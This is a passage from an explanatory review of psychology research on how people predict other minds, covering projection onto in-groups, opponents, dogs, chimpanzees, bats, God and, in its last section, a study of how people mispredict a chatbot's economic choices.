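Many tests of mindreading use fictional characters, so there are no real thoughts to check answers against. Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, filmed eight real people in mock job interviews. Halfway through and at the end, interviewers and candidates privately rated things such as how well they had done, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also completed a questionnaire measuring six personality traits. Fifty-five other people, aged 17 to 25, then watched four interviews and estimated both the traits and the ratings.

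Viewers who misjudged a target's traits also tended to misjudge the target's thoughts. For each point by which viewers overestimated a trait on a five-point scale, their estimates of the targets' ratings were 0.89 points higher relative to the actual ratings. When viewers raised their estimate of a trait by one point as they learned more, their estimates of the ratings rose by 1.20 points.

These effects are tiny on a 100-point scale, but they are averages of larger effects in opposite directions. A viewer who thinks a candidate is very emotional might give a higher estimate of how nervous the candidate thought they seemed, and a lower estimate of how confident the candidate was about getting the job. Across the combinations of trait, question and target, the effect of a one-point trait error had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The effect varied much less when Long and colleagues shuffled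 the trait labels, so it depended on which trait the viewer had misjudged.

Viewers also estimated how strongly personality traits go together in the general population. Those whose estimates were less accurate were slightly worse at judging the targets' traits. A viewer whose estimates were one standard deviation worse misjudged traits by about an extra 0.05 points on the five-point scale (coefficient 0.52).

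The study can't show that people infer thoughts from traits. Viewers always judged the traits first, so they may have chosen later answers to be consistent with those judgments. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that an inferred thought could change someone's view of a trait. Conway and colleagues would expect the relationship, but it explains only a little of the variation in how accurate the predictions were.

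Long and colleagues report that Conway's group had found people better at judging the traits of those similar to themselves. Long, Catmur and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognition facilitates theory of mind through optimal weighting of trait inferences*, found the same advantage, but it was smaller for people who saw themselves inaccurately. People were also more overconfident when they judged someone similar, especially if their view of themselves was wrong. Both results fit the idea that people can use their own minds as a model of others only if they know their own traits accurately.

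Payne and colleagues told 142 Americans how a real person had answered one question about social or political issues, and asked them to predict that person's answer to another on a five-point scale. Participants chose the exact answer 44 per cent of the time when they agreed with the person on the first question, and 38 per cent when they disagreed. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Participants' average confidence was nearly the same in both cases, at 73 out of 100 when they agreed and 71 when they disagreed, but it was a poorer guide to accuracy when they disagreed.

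One possible reason is that participants assumed a person who disagreed with them once would disagree again. *Theory of mind on demand* reports that people generally expect someone who differs from them in one way to differ in others too.

The choice of targets may offer another explanation for the lower accuracy. Payne and colleagues selected people who had given the most common answer to both questions, so a participant who disagreed with the target usually held the less common opinion. The errors may therefore come from unusual minds misjudging typical ones, and the difference in accuracy might shrink or even reverse if the targets had unusual views.

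Lack of effort is a less likely explanation. Payne told Nautilus that "even when we try, we can't do it" (*We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents*). In an earlier study, participants sought at least as much information about people they disagreed with and still judged them less accurately.

Feedback helped in a second experiment, where 90 people learned which of their predictions were wrong and could change them. Their predictions improved more than if they had just ruled out the wrong answer and guessed again. But in the first experiment, learning the true opinions of eight people did not improve predictions about anyone else. Eight people may be too few to show what a whole group thinks, especially since its members differ from one another.

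### Objections to mind-space

These results support the claim that people consider what kind of mind they are dealing with, but they don't show that people represent minds in a space. Someone who sorted others into types, such as "the nervous candidate", could show the same link between traits and thoughts. Conway and colleagues accept that representing other minds would matter even if people did it another way.

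A more specific test would build on how people see faces. After looking at a very wide face for some time, people see other faces as narrower. If people perceive minds the same way, someone who has spent time with very suspicious people should find an average person unusually trusting. So far the evidence is indirect. People who had received generous or unfair offers in a bargaining game reacted differently to later offers.

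The framework also allows almost any characteristic to count as a dimension, so it is easy to blame a failed prediction on a missing one. For that to explain the failure, researchers would have to name the dimension in advance and show that people who represent it make better predictions.

Mind-space doesn't easily explain the curse of knowledge either. People who know where Vicki's violin is make biased predictions about her, even though they learn nothing about her personality from it. Conway and colleagues accept that people differ in how readily they use mind-space, so egocentric errors may occur when people don't use it. But this doesn't explain why they would use their own knowledge instead.

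Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, question the assumption, shared by mind-space and the error model, that good mindreading means getting as close as possible to the true mental state. They argue that the evidence always fits many interpretations. For example, a boy who looks for his chocolate in the blue cupboard may believe that it is there every day except Thursday. People rule out such interpretations by relying on shared assumptions, so a good mindreader makes interpretations that others, including the target, would find plausible and appropriate.

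This objection is serious for questions that may have several acceptable answers, such as why someone left a party early. It matters less for questions the target can answer with a definite figure, such as what temperature they prefer or how they would respond to a survey item. The error model applies only to the second kind.

### Why error need not grow with difference

If Nadia judges similarity correctly, she can lower *w* as *c* falls. Her error is then 1 − *c*², which rises from 0.64 at *c* = 0.6 to 1.00 at *c* = 0 because her own case becomes less informative. The maximum, 1.00, is the error she would make by ignoring her own case. Because her weight is correct, it adds no extra error, and neither does a centre shift once she knows its size.

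She can predict even better if she has other information. A resident who has told her that they like their room at 24 °C is easier to predict than a sister she has never asked, even if the sister is much more like her. A difference between two minds leads to a larger error when the predictor overlooks it or has only their own mind to predict from.

Apperly and colleagues describe a study of 2,612 adolescents and adults that fits this conclusion. Participants interpreted social situations in stories written by young adults from varied backgrounds, and the writers decided which interpretations were correct. Participants generally did better when they resembled the story's writer, but similarity mattered least for those who did best overall. This may be partly because people who get most answers right have little room to improve, but it also suggests that skilled mindreaders can adapt to people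 unlike themselves.

People often project less onto those they see as different, but they can overestimate or underestimate how similar someone is. If Nadia decided that she had nothing in common with her sister and ignored her own preference when predicting her sister's, her error would rise from 0.64 to 1.00. This increase of 0.36 is larger than the 0.25 she adds to her error by giving her own preference a weight of 0.5 when predicting a stranger's.

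## What people do with unlike people, animals and gods

Nadia would do best to give her own taste less weight for people less like her. Psychologists have tested whether people do this. Most of these studies compare people's predictions about groups they belong to (in-groups) with their predictions about groups they don't (out-groups).

### In-groups and out-groups

In a typical study, people rate themselves on a list of traits and then rate a group on the same list. If the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, the people are probably projecting. Jordan Robbins and Joachim Krueger pooled 48 studies in 2005, and *They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me* (Riketta and Sacramento, 2008) reports their average correlations as 0.46 for in-groups and 0.13 for out-groups. People's ratings of themselves therefore account for about 21 per cent of the variation in their ratings of an in-group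 (0.46²), but less than 2 per cent for an out-group.

Such a drop is reasonable if the groups really differ. A nurse has some grounds for thinking that other nurses share more of her habits than accountants do. But researchers also find the drop with minimal groups, which they create for the experiment by a trivial or random procedure. If a coin toss puts Nadia in the red group, the blues are on average as much like her as the other reds are. Her own case is equally good evidence about both groups, so if she projects strongly onto the reds and hardly at all onto the blues, she is wrong about at least one group. If she knows little else about either, she is probably projecting too little onto the blues.

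The correlation for in-groups could also arise because people model themselves on their group. Cadinu and Rothbart (1996), in *Self-anchoring and differentiation processes in the minimal group paradigm*, tested this by giving people new information about either themselves or their group, on dimensions they had never thought about. People were more willing to generalise from themselves to the group than the reverse. Cadinu and Rothbart proposed that people first assume their group is like them, then assume the other group is unlike their own, which would let them form a picture of an out-group without knowing anything about it.

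### Stereotypes in place of the self

Belonging to the same group is only a rough sign of similarity. In experiments published in 2004, Daniel Ames, a psychologist at Columbia University, either measured or changed how similar people felt to a target. People who felt similar projected more and stereotyped less, while people who felt different did the reverse. This was true of both in-groups and out-groups. Ames suggested that projection and stereotyping are alternative ways of filling the same gap in what people know.

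Suppose a keen camper wonders whether a new neighbour would enjoy a weekend in a tent. The camper will rely on their own feelings about tents if the neighbour seems similar to them, but on their idea of what lawyers are like if the neighbour is a lawyer who seems to have nothing in common with them. The second guess is less egocentric, but its accuracy depends on how accurate the camper's idea of lawyers is.

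Some stereotypes of other groups are very inaccurate. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood reported in 2018 that Americans thought 32 per cent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6 per cent were. They also thought 38 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when only about 2 per cent did. Respondents on ordinary incomes would have come much closer if they had assumed that Republicans earned about as much as they did. The stereotype moved their estimates too far from their own incomes, so projecting less made the estimates worse.

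Research on autism offers a more direct test of whether accuracy falls as minds become less alike. In 2016 Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles around to act out mental states, such as one triangle mocking or coaxing the other. Non-autistic viewers understood the animations by non-autistic people better than those by autistic people. Autistic viewers did not understand the animations by autistic people any better than the others, though they should have if similarity were all that mattered. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 72 adults pass a story along chains of people, as in the game of telephone, and found that chains mixing autistic and non-autistic people lost more detail than chains of either alone. When her team repeated the study with 311 people in 2025, mixed chains did no worse. Retelling a story may depend more on memory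 and clear speech than on working out what a listener thinks, so this result is stronger evidence against a general breakdown in communication than against Edey's finding. Two autistic people's minds may also differ as much as those of an autistic and a non-autistic person, in which case a shared diagnosis is a poor measure of similarity.

### Opponents as opposites

A person who stops projecting altogether treats their own traits as irrelevant to the target's. Some people go further and assume that the target is their opposite. *Counter-Projection in a Polarized Political Climate* (Denning, 2022) calls this counter-projection. A tidy person who counter-projects expects an opponent to be messy. They still use themselves as evidence, but with a negative projection weight.

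Counter-projection would be accurate if opponents were opposites, but people who disagree about abortion may both be tidy, like dogs and dislike horror films. In the error model, if the actual similarity *c* between two opponents is slightly positive, at 0.2, someone who ignores their own case has an error of 1.00, compared with 1.21 for someone who projects in reverse with a weight of −0.3.

Riketta and Sacramento tested whether rivalry alone reduces projection. They had 49 students at the University of Tübingen rate themselves on 17 pairs of adjectives, then imagine leading one of two teams that sold lawnmowers. In one version, only the first team to sell 10,000 mowers would win a trip to the Caribbean. In the other, both teams could win, and working together would make it easier. The students' ratings of the other team followed their ratings of themselves in both versions, but more closely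 when the teams cooperated (a standardised coefficient of 0.44) than when they competed (0.33).

These students projected less onto their own imaginary team (0.19) than onto either version of the other team, the reverse of the usual pattern. They always rated the other team first, so they may have treated it as people in general and then thought about what set their own team apart. Rivalry alone did not make them see the other team as their opposite.

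The second experiment used real institutions. Psychology students at the University of Lisbon read that their faculty and a private institute in the city were either competing for money to host a conference or applying for it together. Among the 130 students analysed, the coefficient for the other institute was 0.06 under cooperation and −0.07 under competition. The difference was statistically reliable, but both figures are close to zero, so the competing students were closer to not projecting at all than to projecting in reverse. The manipulation had no detectable effect on how similar the students thought the two institutions were. Something besides perceived similarity may therefore also affect projection, though a single question about two institutions may not capture how similar students felt to the people in them.

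Denning found that Americans counter-projected more onto political opponents when they felt threatened by the opposing group or by the individual they were judging. But stereotyping can produce the same pattern. Suppose Democrats tend to describe themselves as adventurous and have a stereotype of Republicans as cautious. Most Democrats' ratings of a Republican will then be the opposite of their ratings of themselves, even if they don't think about themselves when judging the Republican. Unusual cases, such as a cautious Democrat, can distinguish the two explanations. She will expect a Republican to be cautious if she relies on the stereotype, but adventurous if she counter-projects.

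Denning concluded that stereotyping explained some of the counter-projection, and that it may arise in several ways. She also tried to reduce counter-projection by asking people to recall being in circumstances like the target's. The results were inconsistent, and she judged that the exercise was probably not an effective way to reduce polarisation.

### Knowledge and social distance

In false-belief tasks, participants should ignore anything they know that the character doesn't, whatever the character's background or species. If people always projected less onto characters unlike themselves, they would predict those characters more accurately in these tasks.

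Andrew Todd and colleagues seemed to find this. In their version of the violin task, what German participants knew biased their predictions when the character was Vicki, a German, but not when she was Yesim, who was Turkish. Farrar and Ostojić suspected that the result might be specific to those two groups, so they tested more distant targets. Their British and American participants, all of white Western European descent, made predictions about a character with the same background, a West African character or a dog. In earlier research, Americans had rated dogs as much less similar to themselves than other people were, but still fairly capable of thought.

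In the first experiment, participants might have expected the dog to smell the ball, which would look like a bias. In the next two experiments, Farrar and Ostojić put the containers behind four closed windows. The character, now in the garden, would tap on the window nearest to where they expected the ball to be, and the dog would scratch at it. The table shows how far participants' knowledge moved their predictions, in standard deviations.

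| Experiment | Participants | Same background | West African | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no windows | 283 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 2, windows | 281 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3, windows | 744 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The second experiment alone would have supported Todd's conclusion, but the difference disappeared in the third, which used the same design with far more people. When Farrar and Ostojić combined their data on human characters with Todd's, the bias was 0.43 for in-groups and 0.15 for out-groups, a reliable difference, so distance between human groups may still matter in some cases. They suggest that the division between Germans and Turks may be especially prominent for German participants. The result for the dog is harder to explain if difference by itself reduces egocentric bias. Perhaps people stop projecting only when they have something else to base their prediction on.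 They can infer from a stereotype of dogs that a dog wants the ball, but not which window it will choose.

### The guilty look

Dog owners often say their dogs look guilty after doing something wrong. The dog lowers its head, looks away, tucks in its tail and may slink off. In 2009, Alexandra Horowitz, who studies dog behaviour at Barnard College, tested whether this look is related to misbehaviour.

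Horowitz filmed 14 dogs with their owners. In each trial, the owner told the dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. While the owner was away, the dog either got to eat the treat or did not. The owner then came back and was told, sometimes falsely, whether the dog had eaten it. Owners greeted dogs they believed had obeyed and scolded those they believed had not. Horowitz could therefore separate what the dog had done from what the owner thought it had done.

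The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they had not. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and scolding had the greatest effect on the dogs that had obeyed. Horowitz concluded that the look is a response to the owner's behaviour.

A person who hangs their head after breaking a vase does so because they know they broke it. Owners who saw a dog hang its head near a broken vase mistakenly inferred that it did so for the same reason. Mill reasoned in the same way from his own case to other people's. The dog's body language is similar to the person's but has a different cause, and Hyslop had warned against inferring like causes from like behaviour. The mistake is also hard to correct from experience, because an owner who suspects a dog and speaks sharply to it produces the look that seems to confirm the suspicion.

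Many owners insist that their dogs look guilty before anyone scolds them. In 2015 Ljerka Ostojić and two colleagues tested this by varying whether the dog had eaten a forbidden piece of food and whether the food was still in view when the owner returned. Neither affected how the dogs greeted their owners, and owners who tried to tell from the greeting whether their dog had eaten the food did no better than chance.

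The two experiments show only that the look owners rely on is not a sign of guilt. A dog might still feel guilt and show it in some other way, or not show it at all. Reading the look as guilt is a case of anthropomorphic projection, in which people expect something non-human to work as the average human does. Even owners who rarely feel guilty could make this mistake, because they know how people in general behave.

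### Povinelli against the argument from analogy

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who studied chimpanzees in Louisiana, argued in papers around 2000 that the argument from analogy fails even for them, though they are closer to us than dogs are.

Some of his evidence came from experiments with Timothy Eddy in which young chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. The other had, for example, a bucket over her head or a blindfold on. At first, the chimpanzees avoided someone whose back was turned but otherwise chose more or less at random. An observer would have expected them to beg from the person who could see, because chimpanzees follow each other's gaze and beg with an outstretched hand much as people do.

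Povinelli proposed that chimpanzees and humans inherited many social behaviours from a common ancestor that had no concept of seeing, wanting or believing. Humans later evolved the ability to think about mental states and began to explain these old behaviours in terms of them. Someone who turns to look where a friend is looking may do so through the same old mechanism as a chimpanzee, with a thought about what the friend can see added to it, yet believe that the thought caused the turn. If so, people who argue by analogy from their own behaviour to the chimpanzee's are mistaken about what causes their own.

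Povinelli's argument goes further than the objection that one cannot generalise from a single mind. It also casts doubt on the premise that, in my own case, a particular thought causes a particular behaviour. Bem similarly doubted how well people know the causes of their actions. Still, Povinelli's argument shows only that a shared behaviour might not come from a shared thought, and experiments are needed to find out which behaviours do.

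Later experiments suggested that chimpanzees may understand something about what others see. Brian Hare and colleagues reasoned that chimpanzees often compete for food but rarely get it from one another by begging. In 2000 they showed that low-ranking chimpanzees go for food that a dominant rival cannot see, and tend to avoid food in the rival's view. A sceptic can reply that the animals have learned from experience which food is safe to take, without understanding what seeing is.

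Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues made that reply harder to defend in 2019. They gave apes experience with a new barrier that was opaque for some and see-through close up for others, though both versions looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched a film in which a person stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object the person was looking for. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look first at the place where the person would wrongly expect the object to be, but apes that knew it as see-through did not. Since the barriers in the film looked alike, the difference must have come from what the apes themselves had been able to see through theirs, which suggests that apes project too. Povinelli had recommended tests of this kind, in which an animal can succeed only by drawing on its own experience.

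### Morgan's canon and anthropodenial

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that one should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would do, a rule known as Morgan's canon. One of his examples was his fox terrier Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony had poked his head through the railings in many places until one day he happened to lift the latch and the gate swung open. Over the following weeks he wasted less and less effort before going to the right spot. A visitor who saw only the result might think that Tony understood latches.

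Morgan thought that people could interpret an animal's mind only through their own, the only mind they know directly. He meant his canon as a check on this method, not a reason for psychologists to abandon it. He later added that the canon does not rule out explaining behaviour by a higher mental process when there is independent evidence that the animal is capable of it.

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought many scientists had taken this caution too far. In 1997 he coined the word "anthropodenial" for a refusal to see human-like characteristics in animals, or animal-like ones in ourselves. When chimpanzees put their lips together after a fight, he saw no good reason to call it "mouth-to-mouth contact" instead of a kiss. When they pant hoarsely while another chimpanzee tickles them, he would call it laughter.

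De Waal argued that parsimony can favour the human-like explanation. If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that they inherited both the behaviour and the mental process behind it. The alternative is that the same behaviour came to depend on different processes in a short evolutionary time. The philosopher Elliott Sober has pointed out that Morgan's canon guards against the error of crediting an animal with a mental state it lacks, but not against the opposite error of denying it one that it has.

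The second error can do as much harm. Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they doubted that babies feel pain as adults do. A newborn's nervous system does differ from an adult's, but the surgeons were wrong to conclude from this that newborns didn't need full anaesthesia.

De Waal's argument depends on how closely two species are related. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split only about six or seven million years ago, so the chimpanzee's kiss is fairly good evidence of a human-like motive. De Waal agreed that the name "kissing gourami" is misleading, because these fish press their mouths together when they fight. The resemblance is no evidence of affection, since it did not come from a shared ancestor that kissed. Povinelli would object that even close relatives can differ if one of them has evolved something new, as he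 thinks humans have. Evolutionary distance therefore gives a rough first estimate of how much weight to give the human case, and experiments like Horowitz's can then correct it.

### What it is like to be a bat

That dispute is about mental states that humans have, such as guilt and affection, but an animal may also have states that humans lack. In his 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", the philosopher Thomas Nagel chose bats because nearly everyone agrees that they, as mammals, have experiences, yet most of them find their way by echolocation. These bats make high-pitched cries and use the echoes to judge the distance, size and movement of what lies ahead.

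A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel argues that this tells them only what it would be like for them to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. They have only their own experiences to work from. They can add to these, take parts away or combine them, but they cannot work out from them what it is like to have a sense they have never had. As with the swimming coach and the pupil, the predictor and the one being predicted differ in an ability, but here the predictor is the one who lacks it.

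The history of research on bats shows how people can go wrong about an animal that has a sense they lack. In the 1790s the Italian biologist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still fly around obstacles. The Swiss surgeon Louis Jurine then found that bats with blocked ears collided with things. Nobody could see how hearing would help, since the bats seemed to fly in silence, and the French anatomist Georges Cuvier concluded that they felt their way with their wings. This explanation, which relied on a sense that humans have, remained popular until 1938, when Donald Griffin, a Harvard student, put bats in front of a machine that detected sounds too high for human ears and discovered that they were calling.

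Since then, researchers have used measurement and theory to predict a great deal about bats, without imagining themselves as bats. For example, they can predict how bats speed up their calls as they close in on a moth. Nagel would accept this. He claimed that such facts, however complete, do not tell us what the bat's experience is like, and he used this to argue that physical science leaves something out of its account of the mind. Critics such as Kathleen Akins have replied that nobody knows in advance how much science could reveal about a bat's point of view. The dispute matters less for prediction, because people can learn from other evidence how a missing dimension affects behaviour.

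Nagel also allowed that people can reasonably believe bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, even if we cannot imagine what these feel like to a bat. Human experience can therefore be a fair guide to some aspects of a bat's mind and useless for others.

### What God thinks

Researchers can observe whether a prediction about a bat or a dog comes true, but nobody can do this for God's opinions. Many people still have firm views about what God thinks. Nicholas Epley, who also used sarcastic messages to study egocentric anchoring, examined these views with four colleagues in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009).

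The research began with surveys in which Boston rail commuters, students at the University of Chicago and a national sample of Americans gave their own opinions on issues such as abortion, same-sex marriage and the death penalty, and estimated the opinions of God and of various people. These people included George W. Bush, whose positions were well known, and Bill Gates, whose positions were not (Yong 2009, *Creating God in one's own image*). In every survey, people's own views correlated more strongly with the views they attributed to God than with those they attributed to other people. The comparison with Gates is more informative than the one with Bush, since people who had heard Bush's views had less need to guess.

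A correlation could mean that believers take their views from what they think God wants. To test this, the researchers changed people's opinions and measured whether their estimates of God's opinions changed too. In one experiment, 145 people read a strong argument on one side of the affirmative action debate and a weak one on the other. Those whose strong argument was in favour became more supportive themselves and thought God more likely to be in favour. In another, 59 people wrote and performed a speech about the death penalty, either for their own side or against it. Their attitudes and their estimates of God's attitude moved towards the position in the speech, but their estimates of other people's attitudes did not.

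Seventeen people also gave their own views, and those they attributed to God and the average American, while in a brain scanner. Yong reports that the medial prefrontal cortex, which is more active when people think about themselves than about others, was about as active when they considered God's views as when they considered their own, and less active for the average American's. This fits the other results but adds little, because the sample was small and different kinds of reasoning can use the same region.

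Epley and colleagues showed that believers rely on their own opinions when estimating God's beliefs. They did not show that these estimates are wrong, since there is no independent record of God's beliefs to check them against. The reliance may even be logical. Someone who believes that God is always right and becomes convinced that the death penalty is wrong has to conclude that God thinks so too, but need not conclude the same about Bill Gates. Such a believer would show all the results of the attitude experiments without projecting the way people do onto strangers. The University of Chicago's announcement of the research also notes that people unsure of their own beliefs may still take guidance from what they presume God believes.

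In 2012, Lee Ross, who led the original research on false consensus, and two colleagues found that the views liberal and conservative American Christians attributed to Jesus differed almost as much as their own views. If Jesus would have a definite opinion on each issue, some of these believers must be mistaken, just as the students who accepted the sandwich board and those who refused it could not both be in the majority. But the survey cannot show which group is further from the truth.

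People sometimes imagine a God who disagrees with them. In a study that the John Templeton Foundation describes, adults judged how acceptable various actions were to themselves, to God and to another person called Pat. They expected God to be stricter than themselves or Pat about morally controversial actions. Presumably they had learned from religious teaching that God's standards are high, and used this instead of their own opinion, much as Ames's participants used stereotypes.

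Besides assuming that God approves of what they approve of (self-projection), people assume that God's mind works like a human one (anthropomorphic projection). In 1996 Justin Barrett and Frank Keil asked people to read stories in which God helped someone while also answering a prayer elsewhere. Many later remembered God finishing one task before starting the other, which the stories did not say, though many of the same people said when asked that God can do any number of things at once. Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2018) note that adults often revert to thinking of God's mind as human, and that children take years to fully grasp how the two are supposed to differ. Adults seem to know the correct doctrine but don't always use it, just as people who know that Vicki doesn't know where the violin is still lean towards its actual location.

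*The faces of God in America* quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked in the sixth century BC that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods as horses. In the study, American Christians looked at many pairs of blurred faces and chose the face in each pair that looked more like God. Their choices were then averaged. Older people pictured an older God, and more attractive people a more attractive one. Men and women, however, both followed tradition and pictured an equally masculine God.

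### When people see a human mind

Projection doesn't always weaken as targets become less human. People may project more onto God than onto their neighbours, and as much onto a dog as onto a person. In 2007 Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people attribute human characteristics to non-human things. It treats anthropomorphism as an extension of egocentric reasoning, in which people start from what they know best, themselves and other humans, and adjust if they have better knowledge of the target. In the theory, three factors determine how much people anthropomorphise.

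The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply. This knowledge comes to mind more easily when the target has a face or moves at a human pace, and people who know little about other kinds of mind have less to correct it with. The theory predicts that children should anthropomorphise more than adults, and that people should anthropomorphise a particular animal less as they learn how it works. Similarity matters here, as it did in Ames's experiments.

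The second factor is the wish to understand and predict the target, called effectance motivation. A human-like explanation suggests what the target might do next, so people should be more likely to use one when the target is unpredictable or when they have a strong need for control. In a 2008 experiment, people watched videos of two dogs, one less predictable than the other. Those with a stronger desire for control were more inclined to describe the less predictable dog in human terms. Such descriptions may mislead, since an animal may be unpredictable precisely because it doesn't work like a human.

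The third factor is the need for company. People who lack human contact should be more willing to find a mind in a pet, a gadget or a god. An early study by Epley, Cacioppo and colleagues found that lonelier people attributed more human qualities to gadgets, such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner. *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) repeated that study, with the design reviewed before data collection, and did not find convincing support for the link. The original research also included experiments that briefly made people feel lonely. Lasting loneliness could have less effect than brief loneliness, for instance if lonely people have grown used to it, but the theory did not predict this. Its claim about company is now less secure than its claim about available knowledge.

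## How people predict AI systems

A chatbot has several features that lead people to see human minds in nonhuman things. It writes fluently, often has a name, and works in ways most users know little about. Its choices are easier to check than a dog's guilt or God's view of the death penalty, because researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) compared people's predictions of a chatbot's choices with its actual choices.

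### Choosing on someone's behalf

In January 2025, He and colleagues recruited 300 Americans online and gave them nine problems to play for small amounts of real money. In one, participants could bet up to 100 tokens on a 35 per cent chance of tripling their stake. In others, they could give tokens to a stranger, wait for a larger payment, or cooperate with a partner who might not cooperate in return. In most of these problems, the best choice depends on a person's tastes.

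The participants then learned that a chatbot had faced the same problems. They could read its full instructions, which were to choose for a busy human user and contained nothing about that user's tastes. Participants predicted the chatbot's average answer and earned a bonus if they came within 10 per cent. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the participants did not know this.

He and colleagues give anthropomorphic projection and self-projection a parameter each:

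prediction = average human choice + *r* × *b* + *ρ* × (own choice − average human choice)

Here *b* is the distance from the average human choice to the chatbot's, which is the centre shift in the problem's own units. The parameter *r* is the share of this distance that people anticipate. It is 1 if they anticipate all of it and 0 if they expect the chatbot to choose like an average person. The projection weight is *ρ*. The chatbot didn't know whom it was choosing for, so a participant's own tastes had no influence on its answer. A perfect predictor would therefore have an *r* of 1 and a *ρ* of 0.

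Researchers can measure *r* and *ρ* separately because self-projection cancels out in the group's average. The average prediction therefore gives *r*, and *ρ* is the slope of a line relating each person's prediction to their own choice.

### The number game

In one of the nine problems, everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so 33 is a good choice. If everyone reasons this way, 22 is better, and repeating the reasoning leads to zero. The participants chose 50.65 on average and predicted that the chatbot would choose 48.57, but it chose 24.13.

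The chatbot's number was 26.52 below the participants' average, and their prediction allowed for only 2.08 of this. Dividing one by the other gives an *r* of 0.08. He and colleagues calculate it with a measure they call relative prediction accuracy,

1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|),

where *P* is the average prediction, *Y* the chatbot's average choice and *X* the participants' average choice. Across the nine problems it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the average prediction was always much closer to what people chose than to what the chatbot chose.

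The measure ignores direction, which matters in one of the nine problems. Participants wagered 32 of their 100 tokens on the 35 per cent chance and predicted that the chatbot would wager 36, but it wagered 12. They were wrong about the direction of the difference, yet the measure gives them 0.15, as if they had anticipated some of the gap. In the other eight problems, the average prediction lay between the participants' choice and the chatbot's.

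The slopes for self-projection ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the number game the slope was 0.40, so if one participant picked a number 20 points higher than another did, their prediction of the chatbot's number was on average 8 points higher.

To test whether participants were simply repeating answers they remembered giving, He and colleagues asked them to predict the chatbot's choice in a tenth problem, about sharing 200 tokens, that they had not faced themselves. Those who had given more in the other sharing problems expected the chatbot to give more, while the amounts they had wagered were much less closely related to their predictions. People therefore seem to project something like their own generosity, although someone who remembered giving away half could also have applied the same fraction to the new sum.

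In September 2025, He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict the choices of other participants instead. The slopes for predictions about the chatbot were on average 0.87 times as steep as those for predictions about people, so participants projected their own choices onto the chatbot almost as strongly as onto other people. In the number game, the average prediction was 48.54 for people and 48.57 for the chatbot. People in the second experiment chose 49.30 on average, so the predictions were less than 1 point off for people but 24 points off for the chatbot.

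### Whether the predictions were reasonable

According to the Bayesian defence of projection, a person's own choice is a sample of one from the group they are predicting. A chatbot doesn't belong to any group of people, but the defence can still apply indirectly. If someone believes that developers have trained the chatbot to choose as people do, that person can treat their own choice as evidence about the chatbot as well as about other people.

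This could justify fairly steep slopes. Under standard assumptions, someone whose background knowledge is worth *N* observations should give their own answer a weight of 1/(*N* + 1), even when the answer is a number. The slope of 0.40 in the number game corresponds to an *N* of 1.5, which is very little, but few people have ever watched anyone play this game. In the problem about cooperating with a partner, participants who cooperated put the chatbot's chance of cooperating 15 percentage points higher than those who did not. Someone with no other information could justify a difference of 33 points.

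So if it was fair to assume that the chatbot would behave like an average person, the slopes don't show that people reasoned badly. The participants seem to have relied heavily on this assumption. If they had expected the chatbot to follow human tastes only half as closely as people do, their slopes should have been about half as steep for the chatbot as for people, but they were 0.87 times as steep.

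It is harder to say whether they should have known better. In the simplest sharing problem, the chatbot gave away 49 of 100 tokens, while people gave 27 and predicted that it would give 32. A user might have guessed that a chatbot trained to be agreeable would also be generous. But someone with little experience of chatbots has few other clues, and careful reasoners can all be wrong in the same direction about something new to them.

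If people reason as the defence supposes, their predictions should improve with evidence. In a study by He and colleagues, participants who used AI tools at least two days a week projected about as strongly as the others and were no more accurate. Participants who had spent longer than most on a prediction projected only slightly less. These results weaken the defence only if using a chatbot teaches people how it would handle money, and drafting emails with one probably doesn't. A stronger test would show people some of the chatbot's choices and see whether their own choices still influenced their predictions as much, as Krueger and Clement did with 20 strangers.

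### When a better assistant does more harm

He and colleagues also worked out how these errors could affect people who let AI make decisions for them. One result is that a user who projects can be worse off with a better assistant.

Suppose Leo donates to charities he has no time to research. His usual sum is typically £10 away from what he would give with full information. His AI assistant can judge the charities but would always give £21 too much. Leo's *r* is 0.5, so he expects it to be £10.50 off and keeps giving his usual sum. Then an update reduces the assistant's error to £19. Leo now expects it to be £9.50 off, so he hands over the decision, and his typical error rises from £10 to £19.

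The harm occurs only while the assistant's error is between £10 and £20. Leo doesn't use the assistant if the error is above £20, and he is right to use it if the error is below £10. The example assumes that he never finds out what the assistant gave. Someone who checked their bank statement would soon have reason to raise their estimate of the error.

In the theoretical model, self-projection also leads people to delegate too much, and it can leave people with less unusual tastes worse off than those with extremely unusual ones. Someone with extremely unusual tastes can see, even after projecting, that the chatbot won't share them, and so decides for themselves. Someone whose tastes are a little less unusual may trust the chatbot and end up with a choice that suits the average person. The experiment did not test these results, because participants could not delegate.

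### What people find difficult

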